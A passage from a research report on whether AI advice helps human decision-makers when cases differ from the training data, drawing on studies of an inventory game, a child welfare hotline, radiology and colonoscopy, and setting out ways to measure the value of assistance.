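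The type of mistake the AI made also affected the results. These volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than blocked ones, so they did better with an AI that missed few blockages but raised more false alarms, which they could reject. Inkpen and colleagues kept overall accuracy constant across the three AIs, so the human-AI gap can't explain this benefit. A distribution shift could leave the gap unchanged while replacing errors that people can catch with ones they can't.

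### Teams that beat both in an inventory game

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found clear complementary performance in a setting where conditions changed. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they repeatedly ordered stock for a shop. A conventional ordering algorithm recommended an amount, assuming that demand would follow its past pattern and that every order would arrive on schedule. In one condition, participants saw only this recommendation. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning. Scores are profits as a share of the revenue from meeting all demand.

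| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person who sees advice from both | 0.534 |

The full team scored about 10% higher than the better of the person and the language model (p = 0.0001). The two performed similarly, which fits the comparable-accuracy hypothesis. But the "human alone" already had the algorithm's help, so the study measures what a language model adds to an existing human-algorithm team and can't show how well people would do with no advice.

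The advantage varied across the game's three scenarios. Baek and colleagues also estimated how much better the average participant did with the language model than the participant or the model did alone, whichever was better. The estimated gain was clearly positive in only one scenario, and slightly negative in another, where the model did well by itself.

The participants' changes to the language model's recommended orders suggest where they added value. They often changed its recommendations just after a jump in demand. In a scenario where some orders never arrived, the algorithm kept counting the missing stock as on its way, and the language model didn't always detect this. Participants in that scenario ordered more than the language model recommended.

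Lost orders were out-of-distribution for the algorithm in the sense that they broke its assumptions. In a separate test without people, on 440 simulated scenarios with unreliable deliveries, the algorithm scored 0.154 and a language model that could overrule it scored 0.385. The players could see that a delivery had not come, work out why the algorithm's advice was wrong and correct the next order. A judge assessing a 19-year-old would lack these advantages.

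## Evidence from deployed systems and clinical practice

Like the players in the inventory game, staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could see information that their software had missed. In 2016 and 2017 the software sometimes showed wrong risk scores, but staff could look up the records behind them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the staff's decisions with the scores the software should have shown.

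### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. Two models, trained on reports from 2010 to 2014, estimate each child's chance of being placed outside the home and of being reported to the hotline again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the software labels the report a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

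The faulty database queries that supplied the models' inputs sometimes returned zero where a family's records held another value, so the models worked from an incomplete history. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice. Some differences between the displayed and recalculated scores don't come from the faulty queries, because records also change as a case develops, for example when a different adult becomes the suspected perpetrator.

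Workers paid attention to the score. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the county introduced it, probably because staffing limits how many families the county can investigate. But they chose different reports. Among those that should have been labeled mandatory, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

Call workers also departed from the score, more often when it was wrong. They screened in 66% of the reports that the software labelled mandatory, but 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They compensated better for scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. After visiting, social workers provided services to more than half of the families whose correct score was higher and 15% of the others, so the call workers seem to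 have picked the right families. When scores were too high, their compensation was clear only at the top of the scale.

These figures don't prove that workers recognised the errors. A worker who never looked at the score would also have agreed with the correct one more than with the faulty one, because the correct score summarises the family's real history. The same problem arose in the bail experiment with the people who judged young defendants without seeing any advice. A proper baseline would be workers' decisions on the same reports with no score. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no such baseline, because they couldn't reproduce the fault on reports from before August 2016.

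Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, workers screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Yet that share had risen by 13 percentage points since the software was introduced. This is puzzling, because if the displayed score made no difference for these families, it can't explain the rise. Perhaps the families with badly underestimated scores were unlike the others. The fault left history out of the score, so the largest errors presumably affected families with long records, which a worker would notice on opening the file.

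De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original data was a key reason for the good results. Workers had also learned the job before the software existed, and staff hired later might check less. The software did not explain its scores. If it had listed the inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the files.

People may also accept some errors more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study of Maryland courts, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

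A score computed from wrong inputs is a different problem from a score for an unfamiliar case. In Allegheny County, the families were ordinary and the model was working as designed, but some of its inputs were wrong, so anyone who opened the file had better information than the model. Under most distribution shifts, the inputs are right, but the model has learned too little about such cases to use those inputs well. A judge who looks up a 19-year-old's record finds the same information the model received, and recalculating the score would not make it correct.

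The false zeros were also a distribution shift in a narrow sense, because the model had learned from accurate histories. They resemble the earlier example of temperatures recorded in Fahrenheit. Experienced staff can apparently work around such failures. Cases that are both unfamiliar to the model and hard for people are a more severe test.

### How much accuracy models lose at other hospitals

Hospitals often use diagnostic models trained on data from other hospitals' patients. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on both data from the development site and outside data. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, more than 80% did worse on the outside data, and 24% did substantially worse. *Assessing the generalizability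 of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) gives the threshold for a substantial drop as 0.10 in AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

Average losses are smaller than those figures might suggest. In *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), a review that could compare internal and external results for 77 studies, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Suleman and colleagues' own review covers only six studies of CT and MRI scans, with a median AUC drop of about 0.03.

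AUC can also hide a change in the kind of error a model makes. One model in that review was built to detect neck fractures. When researchers tested it on older trauma patients, its sensitivity (the share of patients with a fracture it caught) stayed at about 85%, but its specificity (the share of patients without a fracture it cleared) fell from 94% to 70%. The size of the fall is uncertain because this was the review's weakest study, with 50 selected patients with fractures and 50 without.

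*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) pooled more studies and found the opposite pattern. Sensitivity was 94% in the 14 studies that used internal test data and 85% in the 16 that used external data. Specificity was similar, at 91% and 92% respectively. The two groups mostly tested different models on different fractures, so the comparison is only rough. If a hospital saw the same drop in sensitivity, the model would miss 15 of every 100 patients with fractures instead of six. Missed fractures are probably harder for a radiologist to correct than false alarms, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

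Even when models lose little accuracy on average at new sites, their performance at a particular hospital is hard to predict. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), pooled sensitivity was 92% in studies with only internal testing and 90% in studies with external testing, but the 95% prediction interval for a new external study ran from 32% to 99%. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists one brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at another hospital. Another listed model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when the patients spoke a language missing from its training data.

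These reviews measure how much the model's performance declines on outside patients, but not how accurate doctors are on the same patients, so they can't show whether the gap between doctors and the model changed.

### Clinicians with and without AI at new sites

Few studies appear to test clinicians with and without a model at a hospital new to the model. Determining whether assistance is less valuable there would also require the same test at the model's original hospital, which the studies described here don't report.

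*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026) tested five clinicians on images from outside the model's development data. With the model's help, the three junior clinicians' average AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.818. The two senior radiologists scored above 0.86 without help. The reported changes in the junior clinicians' sensitivity were 7.7 and 15.4 percentage points. These match 1/13 and 2/13, so the test set may have contained as few as 13 fractures.

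*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) gives results for all three arms. Intussusception is an emergency, mostly in young children, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Three radiologists looked for it on abdominal X-rays. The last column below is the average of the other two, which would be the accuracy if half the children had the condition.

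| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7 | 77.1 | 63.4 |
| AI alone | 81.7 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Radiologists with AI | 47.6 | 93.0 | 70.3 |

By that average, the value of assistance was +6.9 points and the accuracy gain was −11.4. The radiologists used the AI almost entirely to dismiss false alarms. Nearly 80% of the improvement in specificity came from one radiologist, who had cleared only 55% of the healthy children without help. The AI caught 81.7% of the sick children and the assisted radiologists caught 47.6%, so they must have rejected at least four in ten of its correct warnings. The radiologists lost most of the possible benefit at this new site by relying too little on the model, even though it was much more accurate than they were.

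In a third study, *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies* (2025), four trainee radiologists read 50 outside scans twice, four weeks apart. The study reports that the model improved their performance. The researchers didn't recruit experts, because early results suggested the model wasn't good enough to help them. All three studies are small, and each shows at most that assistance can still help some doctors on outside data.

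Larger studies of AI-assisted reading tend not to show how teams perform on out-of-distribution inputs. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, but did not separate results from familiar hospitals and new ones. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025) used patients on whom the AI had already done well. The researchers write that testing on new outside data was beyond the study's scope but essential before wider use.

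### Assistance in everyday colonoscopy

Colonoscopy has the most evidence from ordinary practice. Software analyzes the live video and marks possible polyps, some of which are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The software can't steer a colonoscope, so these studies have no detection rate for the AI alone and can estimate only the value of its assistance.

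*A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (2024), an international randomised trial with experienced doctors, found no significant increase in adenoma detection. It contrasts this with increases in the detection rate of 8.1 points in 21 pooled trials and 3.8 points at a non-university clinic. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* followed three doctors at a rural centre who were not specialists in digestive diseases. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* includes a trial with 1,373 patients in which doctors working unaided already found adenomas in more than half of the patients.

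In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after they used the software. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Setting | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
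|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pooled trials | 35.9 | 44.0 | +8.1 |
| Clinic outside a university | 33.7 | 37.5 | +3.8 |
| Rural centre | 30.1 | 35.8 | +5.6 |
| Trial with high unaided detection | 53.9 | 54.7 | +0.8 |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9 | 39.5 | +7.6 |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3 | 26.7 | −1.6 |

The value of assistance varies from place to place, but distribution shift may explain little of this variation. None of these studies measured how far the patients differed from the software's training data. Differences between doctors could also explain the variation. In Norway, only the less experienced doctors benefited, although the experienced ones worked at the same clinics with the same software. The rural and Norwegian figures also compare different periods, so other changes over time may have contributed.

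### When using AI changes what people can do without it

Subtracting unaided accuracy from team accuracy assumes that the unaided figure is stable. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found evidence at four Polish clinics that it may not be. The clinics introduced detection software at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the roughly three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done with the software off in the following three months. The fall of 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

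With the software on, the rate in the later period was 25.3%. The estimated effect of assistance is therefore +2.9 points compared with unaided work in the same months, and −3.1 points compared with unaided work before the software was introduced. Neither difference is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may likewise come from weaker performance by doctors whose software was off.

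The researchers favour the explanation that people who rely on the software become less motivated and attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. But their own study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that doctors did quicker examinations because the clinics were busier.

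The detection rate with the software on is also ambiguous. Busier clinics or different patients could explain why both later rates, with and without the software, are below 28.4%. A loss of skill could also explain this if the software made up for only part of it.

The decline may also have been mostly in less serious growths. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after. They found cancer in 0.8% of patients before and 1.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance.

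In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, as people do when a tool reliably takes over a task. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the software off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and say researchers still need to establish whether the effect is real.

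Pedersen and colleagues' results are more reassuring. After the clinics removed the software, experienced doctors found polyps in 27.2% of examinations, compared with 28.3% before they had used it. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes the adjusted ratio of 0.69 from Poland, so a decline as large as the Polish one is unlikely. Less experienced doctors showed no significant change either.

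The two results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not capture much of the loss if doctors mainly miss small polyps after using AI. Pedersen and colleagues mention a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline over three years, though the doctors may have improved with experience.

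Doctors who learn with the software from the start may be more vulnerable because they have less unaided skill to fall back on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five trials and found that the software helped such doctors while it was on. It names their later unaided performance as the priority for research.

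Doctors who lose skill would probably correct a smaller share of the AI's mistakes, and these corrections matter most on unfamiliar cases. A hospital that estimated this share before adopting the software could overestimate its doctors' ability to catch the software's mistakes.

### What the FDA asks about devices in use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic AI. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks how companies, hospitals and others measure the performance of AI-enabled devices once they are in use. The FDA released it on September 30, 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*), and accepted replies until December 1. The document is meant for discussion and imposes no requirements.

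The FDA treats distribution shift as a central concern. It notes that changes in patients, clinical practice and data can make a device less reliable. It also notes that developers often evaluate devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asks which measures people use for safety, effectiveness and reliability, where their data come from, how they detect a decline in performance and what they do about it.

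Most of the questions concern the device's performance, not the team's. One group covers human-AI interaction, including how usage patterns and users' behaviour influence the device's performance, and which designs or training keep its use safe. No question covers how clinicians' accuracy with the device compares with their accuracy without it, or whether their unaided skill changes, though respondents could propose such measures in reply to the open question about metrics.

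In the intussusception study, the model's sensitivity was 81.7%, but the radiologists using it caught fewer than half of the sick children. A hospital that monitored only the device could miss this problem, because the model's sensitivity might look satisfactory in a monthly report. A separate audit of assisted and unaided work, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, would reveal it, although the hospital would need a sampling plan because it can't check every case.

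Evidence submitted before approval sometimes includes team results. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examines products approved in Japan, several of which had tests comparing doctors' performance with and without the software. In one such test, on 232 cases from several US sites, AUC rose from 0.744 without the software to about 0.786 with it. The published result isn't broken down by site, so a hospital can't tell whether the benefit was similar across sites.

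### Field records and controlled experiments

Records from deployed systems show what trained people do when their decisions have consequences. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately showing call workers wrong scores would have been unethical. Records also include pressures that experiments usually leave out. For example, when the number of investigators is fixed, moving a family to the front of the queue because of a high score pushes another family back. Only long use can reveal whether people lose skills, because a participant who judges 20 or 30 cases in an afternoon has no time to lose one.

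Experiments allow comparisons that the records don't. Social workers visited only the families that call workers screened in, so the county doesn't know what they would have found at the rest. In the nurse study, the researchers knew which patients were emergencies, and they could attribute the harm to the misleading predictions because the study included a condition without AI. The call workers seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the nursing students did, perhaps because they had more experience and a database to consult. But this comparison is uncertain because there is no baseline for how the call workers perform without AI.

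Clinics can combine some of these strengths by switching software on and off at random, since the patients seen with and without it then come from the same months. But this comparison can't show what the doctors would have found if their clinics had never introduced the software. Estimating that would require a comparison with similar clinics that didn't use it over the same period.

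## How to measure the value of AI assistance under deployment shift

A hospital can measure how much its software helps current patients by switching it on and off at random. To predict how much it would help patients unlike those in the training data, researchers must test people and the model on such patients, then estimate how often the hospital will see them. The relevant comparison depends on the decision the hospital is making.

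| Decision | Comparison | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to show staff the AI's advice | Team against human alone | Value of assistance |
| Whether to keep a person in the process | Team against AI alone | Accuracy gain |
| Whether to replace people with the AI | AI alone against human alone | Human-AI gap |

Amin and colleagues call it augmentation when AI advice improves people's decisions and impairment when it worsens them. Augmentation alone doesn't show that a person should make the decision. In the earlier worked example, advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the team was 11 points less accurate than the AI alone. If the law requires a human decision, only the first row of the table is relevant.

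### Three arms and two kinds of case

Researchers should test the AI alone, people alone, and people with the AI's advice on the same familiar cases and the same shifted cases, which gives six accuracy figures. For the AI alone, they can run the model once on every case and store its answers. They randomly assign people to work with or without the advice, and everyone judges both kinds of case in a random order.

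The effect of the shift on the value of assistance is a difference between two differences:

(team − human alone on shifted cases) − (team − human alone on familiar cases).

This calculation separates the effect of the advice from any change in how hard the cases are for unaided people. It can reveal a lost benefit only if the advice helped on familiar cases, which it didn't measurably do in the recidivism tasks described earlier. As Shaoshan Liu recommends, researchers who also test deliberately bad advice should report the benefit of normal advice alongside the loss from bad advice.

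### Choosing and grading the shifts

Researchers should choose the shifts before they see the model's results on them. Liu and colleagues picked the split and the random sample that gave the largest drop in AI accuracy, and doing this in an evaluation would exaggerate the harm from the shift. It is better to base the shifts on the deployment plan, which may include using the software at a children's hospital or on a different scanner.

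The severity of the shift also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. It could be the number of years between a defendant's age and the youngest age in the training data, or the share of a patient's record that is missing. By testing several levels of severity, researchers can look for the point where assistance starts to do harm, which an average over mild and severe shifts would hide.

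Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, graded shifts this way for models that detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. They added noise and blur at five strengths each. Blur made little difference to most models, while noise did more damage. They also tested the models on photographs from a camera that was missing from the training data, and no model was accurate enough to use on these. Artificial distortions are easy to grade, but testing only those would have missed the most serious failure.

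### Difficulty, case mix and participants

Researchers can separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the cases by matching familiar and shifted cases on unaided accuracy. This takes a pilot study with different participants, because some cases will look easy or hard in the pilot by chance. Matching also removes real differences in difficulty, so researchers need a random sample of each kind of case to estimate the value of assistance in deployment.

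The proportions of different cases can affect people's accuracy even when the cases themselves stay the same. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without AI advice or feedback. Some saw equal numbers of each kind, and for others 90% were of one kind. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the pictures, but only 62% when they made up 90%. The same thing happened when most galaxies were not smooth.

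People did better on the rare kind of picture and worse on the common kind, so the average of the two accuracy rates hardly changed. Overall accuracy fell from 75% to about 65% because most pictures were of the common kind. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even split and began to doubt their judgement after giving the same answer many times. An experiment with equal numbers of healthy and sick patients may therefore give a wrong estimate of doctors' accuracy in a clinic where nearly everyone is healthy. The estimate may also be wrong if the proportions of familiar and shifted cases in an experiment differ from those in deployment.

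If a study mixes ordinary and shifted cases in the same proportions as deployment, each participant sees few shifted cases. One solution is to give most participants this realistic mix and a smaller group an equal number of each kind, then compare the two groups' accuracy on the same shifted cases. If their accuracy is similar, researchers can combine the groups.

Participants should be the people who will do the work, with as much practice on the tool as they would normally get. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that members of the public underused an AI's help with fact-checking, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They contrast this with an earlier study of professional radiologists, who underweighted the AI's information but weren't overconfident in their own. Although both groups underused the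 AI, they might respond differently if it became less accurate.

### How many people and cases

Let N be the number of people in each group, with and without advice, and J the number of cases of each kind. The variance of the estimated difference between the two values of assistance is roughly

A/N + B/J.

A reflects variation between people, and B reflects variation between cases in how much the advice helps. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the variance of the estimated difference must be at most δ²/7.85.

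Suppose each person judges ten cases of each kind, and accuracies are between 60% and 74%. Chance variation in people's scores then adds about 0.088 to A. If people also differ in how well they cope with the shift, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that adds another 0.020, bringing A to about 0.108. For B, suppose advice has the same effects as in the LSAT experiment, raising accuracy by 25 points where the AI is right and lowering it by 14 where it is wrong. If the AI is right 65% of the time, B is about 0.068. The table shows how many people each group needs.

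| Difference to detect | 180 cases of each kind | 400 cases of each kind | 1,000 cases of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 points | Impossible | 730 | 430 |

With 180 cases of each kind, no number of participants is enough to detect a five-point difference, because the AI may happen to get unusually many of the shifted cases wrong.

Researchers can remove most of B without adding cases to the experiment if the effect of advice depends mainly on whether the AI is right. They estimate the effect separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, then weight the two estimates by the AI's accuracy on a much larger labelled set. This is cheaper than extending the experiment because running the model on thousands of extra cases requires labels but no participants.

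For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate the experiment many times and count how often the analysis detects the effect. Pesenti and colleagues did this and estimated that 210 people would give an 84% chance of detecting a small interaction between the mix of galaxies and the kind of galaxy. Agarwal and colleagues, who collected 80,000 judgements in their second experiment, could reliably detect a difference of 1.4 points between two arrangements. If half of their cases had been familiar and half shifted, the smallest difference they could have reliably detected between the effect on familiar cases and the effect on shifted cases would have been about 2.8 points.

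### Weighting by the deployment mix

Evaluators have to weight the results for each kind of case by how often they expect it in use. In an invented example, assistance raises accuracy by 0.14 on familiar cases and lowers it by 0.10 on shifted ones.

| | Familiar | Shifted | 20% shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.620 |
| AI alone | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.780 |
| Team | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.712 |
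| Value of assistance | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.092 |

If s is the share of shifted cases, then

average value of assistance = 0.14(1 − s) − 0.10s = 0.14 − 0.24s.

The value of assistance is +0.092 when a fifth of cases are shifted, and it falls to zero when the shifted share reaches 0.14/0.24, or about 58%. This break-even share is only as precise as the estimates behind it. If the loss on shifted cases could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16, the break-even share ranges from 78% down to 47%.

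The AI alone is the most accurate option until about 52% of cases are shifted, the team is best between 52% and 58%, and people alone are best above that. When 20% of cases are shifted, a hospital that must leave decisions to doctors should give them the AI, although the AI alone would be nearly seven percentage points more accurate than the team.

If software could recognise every shifted case and hide the advice, the value of assistance when 20% of cases are shifted would rise from 0.092 to 0.112. A more realistic detector that catches 80% of shifted cases, but also hides the advice on 10% of familiar ones, would raise it only to 0.097, because the benefit lost on familiar cases would offset most of the harm avoided on shifted ones.

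Most deployments involve several kinds of shift. Each kind needs its own estimate of the value of AI assistance, weighted by how often that shift occurs. For example, a hospital may see many patients from a new age group but very few scans from a faulty machine.

### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy weights a missed disease and a false alarm equally. Suppose assistance has these effects per 100 cases, where scenarios A and B are two ways of adding ten errors on shifted cases.

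| | Change in misses | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | −8 | −6 |
| Shifted cases, scenario A | +9 | +1 |
| Shifted cases, scenario B | −2 | +12 |

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the break-even share of shifted cases is 58% in both scenarios. If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, assistance prevents the equivalent of 46 false alarms per 100 familiar cases. In scenario A, it adds the equivalent of 46 per 100 shifted cases, so the break-even share falls to 50%. In scenario B, it adds the equivalent of only two, so the break-even share rises to 96%. If a miss is worse than six false alarms, assistance in scenario B is worthwhile whatever the mix of familiar and shifted cases.

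People often disagree about the cost ratio, so Ben-Michael and colleagues repeat their statistical test for many ratios. They identify the ratios at which they can rule out that unaided decisions are better, those at which they can rule out that assisted decisions are better, and those at which they can rule out neither. This is more useful than a single result because readers can look up the ratio they consider right.

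The number of misses also depends on how common the disease is, which may change between the test and the clinic. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes how to evaluate classifiers when the disease rate is unknown. The method uses the relative severity of the two errors and a distribution over the conditions in which the classifier might be used. Researchers could calculate the value of assistance in the same way, for each plausible combination of disease rate, relative error severity and share of shifted cases.

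### When the mix or the correct answers are unknown

Before deployment, researchers may be able to give only a range for the share of shifted cases. In the example above, the value of assistance falls from +0.128 to +0.044 as the share rises from 5% to 40%. It stays positive throughout, so the decision is the same anywhere in that range. If the share could be as high as 70%, the value could be −0.028, and the hospital would need better information before deciding.

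A range like this leaves out shifts that nobody thought to test, but researchers can calculate the most harm those shifts could do. At worst, assistance reduces people's accuracy to zero. If 5% of cases are of an untested kind that unaided people get right 65% of the time, assistance can therefore lower overall accuracy by at most 3.25 points on those cases. That loss wouldn't cancel the benefit if 20% or 40% of the other cases were shifted, but it could if 50% were.

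Once the system is in use, the hospital can draw a random sample of live cases and have experts label them. About 380 cases are enough to estimate a 20% share of shifted cases to within four percentage points. The experts shouldn't see the AI's answer, because they might copy its mistakes. Random sampling can miss rare problems. If 1% of patients have an unusual implant that confuses the model, there is a 5% chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them. The hospital could add cases that a detector flags as unusual, but checking only flagged cases would miss failures in cases the detector doesn't flag.

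Small declines take a long time to detect. Suppose the team starts at 74% accuracy and the hospital labels 200 cases a month. The hospital would probably notice a ten-point drop within a month, but would need about 1,700 labelled cases, or more than eight months, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop. Detecting a drop would show only that the team had become less accurate. The advice may be as useful as before, since the cases may have become harder for everyone.

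To measure the value of assistance in use, the hospital has to randomly select some cases for doctors to decide without it. If doctors are right on about 65% of cases, the hospital needs about 2,900 cases to detect a five-percentage-point benefit when half are unaided, and about 8,000 when only a tenth are. If shifted cases are a fifth of the total, it needs five times as many cases to measure the effect on shifted cases alone. The hospital also can't use unaided decisions to measure any skill that doctors have already lost.

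Randomly assigning which cases come with advice can make it possible to measure the value of that advice even when the decision hides the correct answer. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants, a judge without advice releases 60 who stay out of trouble and 15 who don't. With advice, the judge releases 63 who stay out of trouble and 14 who don't, so advice has prevented one wrongful release. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If three more of them were released with advice, three fewer wrongly faced bail, so we can conclude that advice prevented four errors in total without knowing how many harmless people still faced bail.

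Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a random draw determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The judge's decision differed from the assessment's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge didn't see it and about 25% when the judge did, but the judge's error rate didn't significantly change. Upper and lower bounds on the AI's error rate were enough to show that following every recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made when predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who didn't need it. The method assumes that advice on one case doesn't influence decisions on others, which may not be true if a judge learns from the tool.

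### Choosing between automation and assistance

An organisation can also automate some cases and leave others to people. Agarwal and colleagues show how to make this choice for yes-or-no questions by measuring how people respond to the AI's stated probabilities. Their method uses three inputs:

- x is the AI's stated probability that the answer is yes. It must be calibrated, so that the answer is yes in 80% of the cases rated 0.80.
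- V(x) is the share of cases people get right when they see x.
- F is the distribution of x, or how often the AI gives each probability.

Acting on the AI's answer alone is correct with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If people's accuracy, V(x), is higher than that, a person should decide the case. Otherwise, the organisation should automate it. Averaging the higher of these two accuracies over F, the distribution of x, predicts the accuracy of the whole system. For some shapes of V, people are more accurate when the system hides or simplifies the probability, but in this experiment, showing it in full was best for the cases people decided.

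To measure V, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to each judge 30 statements as true or false after showing them GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. People could search online, and they learned the right answer after each statement. When the AI's probability was 0.50, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people were less accurate than the AI, so the best policy was to let the AI judge those statements alone. A second experiment with new participants tested the predictions.

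| Arrangement | Expected accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3 | 68.9 |
| People decide everything with its probability | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8 | 74.7 |

The AI alone scored 73.3%. When people decided every case, AI assistance raised the score by about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. The value of assistance therefore depends on which cases people still have to decide.

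A distribution shift can change all three inputs. Researchers can measure the new F without labels by running the model on new cases, but they need labelled cases to check calibration. They need people to judge the new cases to check V.

Suppose that after a shift, statements the AI rates at 0.81 are true only 65% of the time. The old policy would still automate these cases, with 65% accuracy. If engineers recalibrate the AI to report 0.65, the measured V predicts that people would be right about 67% of the time, so people should now decide these cases. If people see the uncorrected 0.81, V can't be used to predict their accuracy, because it describes responses to calibrated probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues note that engineers can recalibrate for slow changes, but a sudden one may cause harm before they have enough labels.

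V could change even if the AI stays calibrated. If the new statements concern events with little coverage online, people may find less evidence themselves and be less accurate at every x. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x, which was not exactly true even without a shift. People without the AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for them. A shift could reverse that pattern if the AI became confident about statements that people found hard.

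Researchers can test the assumption by measuring V separately on familiar and shifted cases after recalibrating the AI for each. If the two V curves match, researchers can predict the best policy for the new cases from F and the recalibrated probabilities. If the curves differ, they need new data on people.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the old V to predict the effect of a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. The calculation changes the AI but not the kind of statement, so it doesn't show whether V would still hold for different kinds of statements.

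### Routing cases to people or the model

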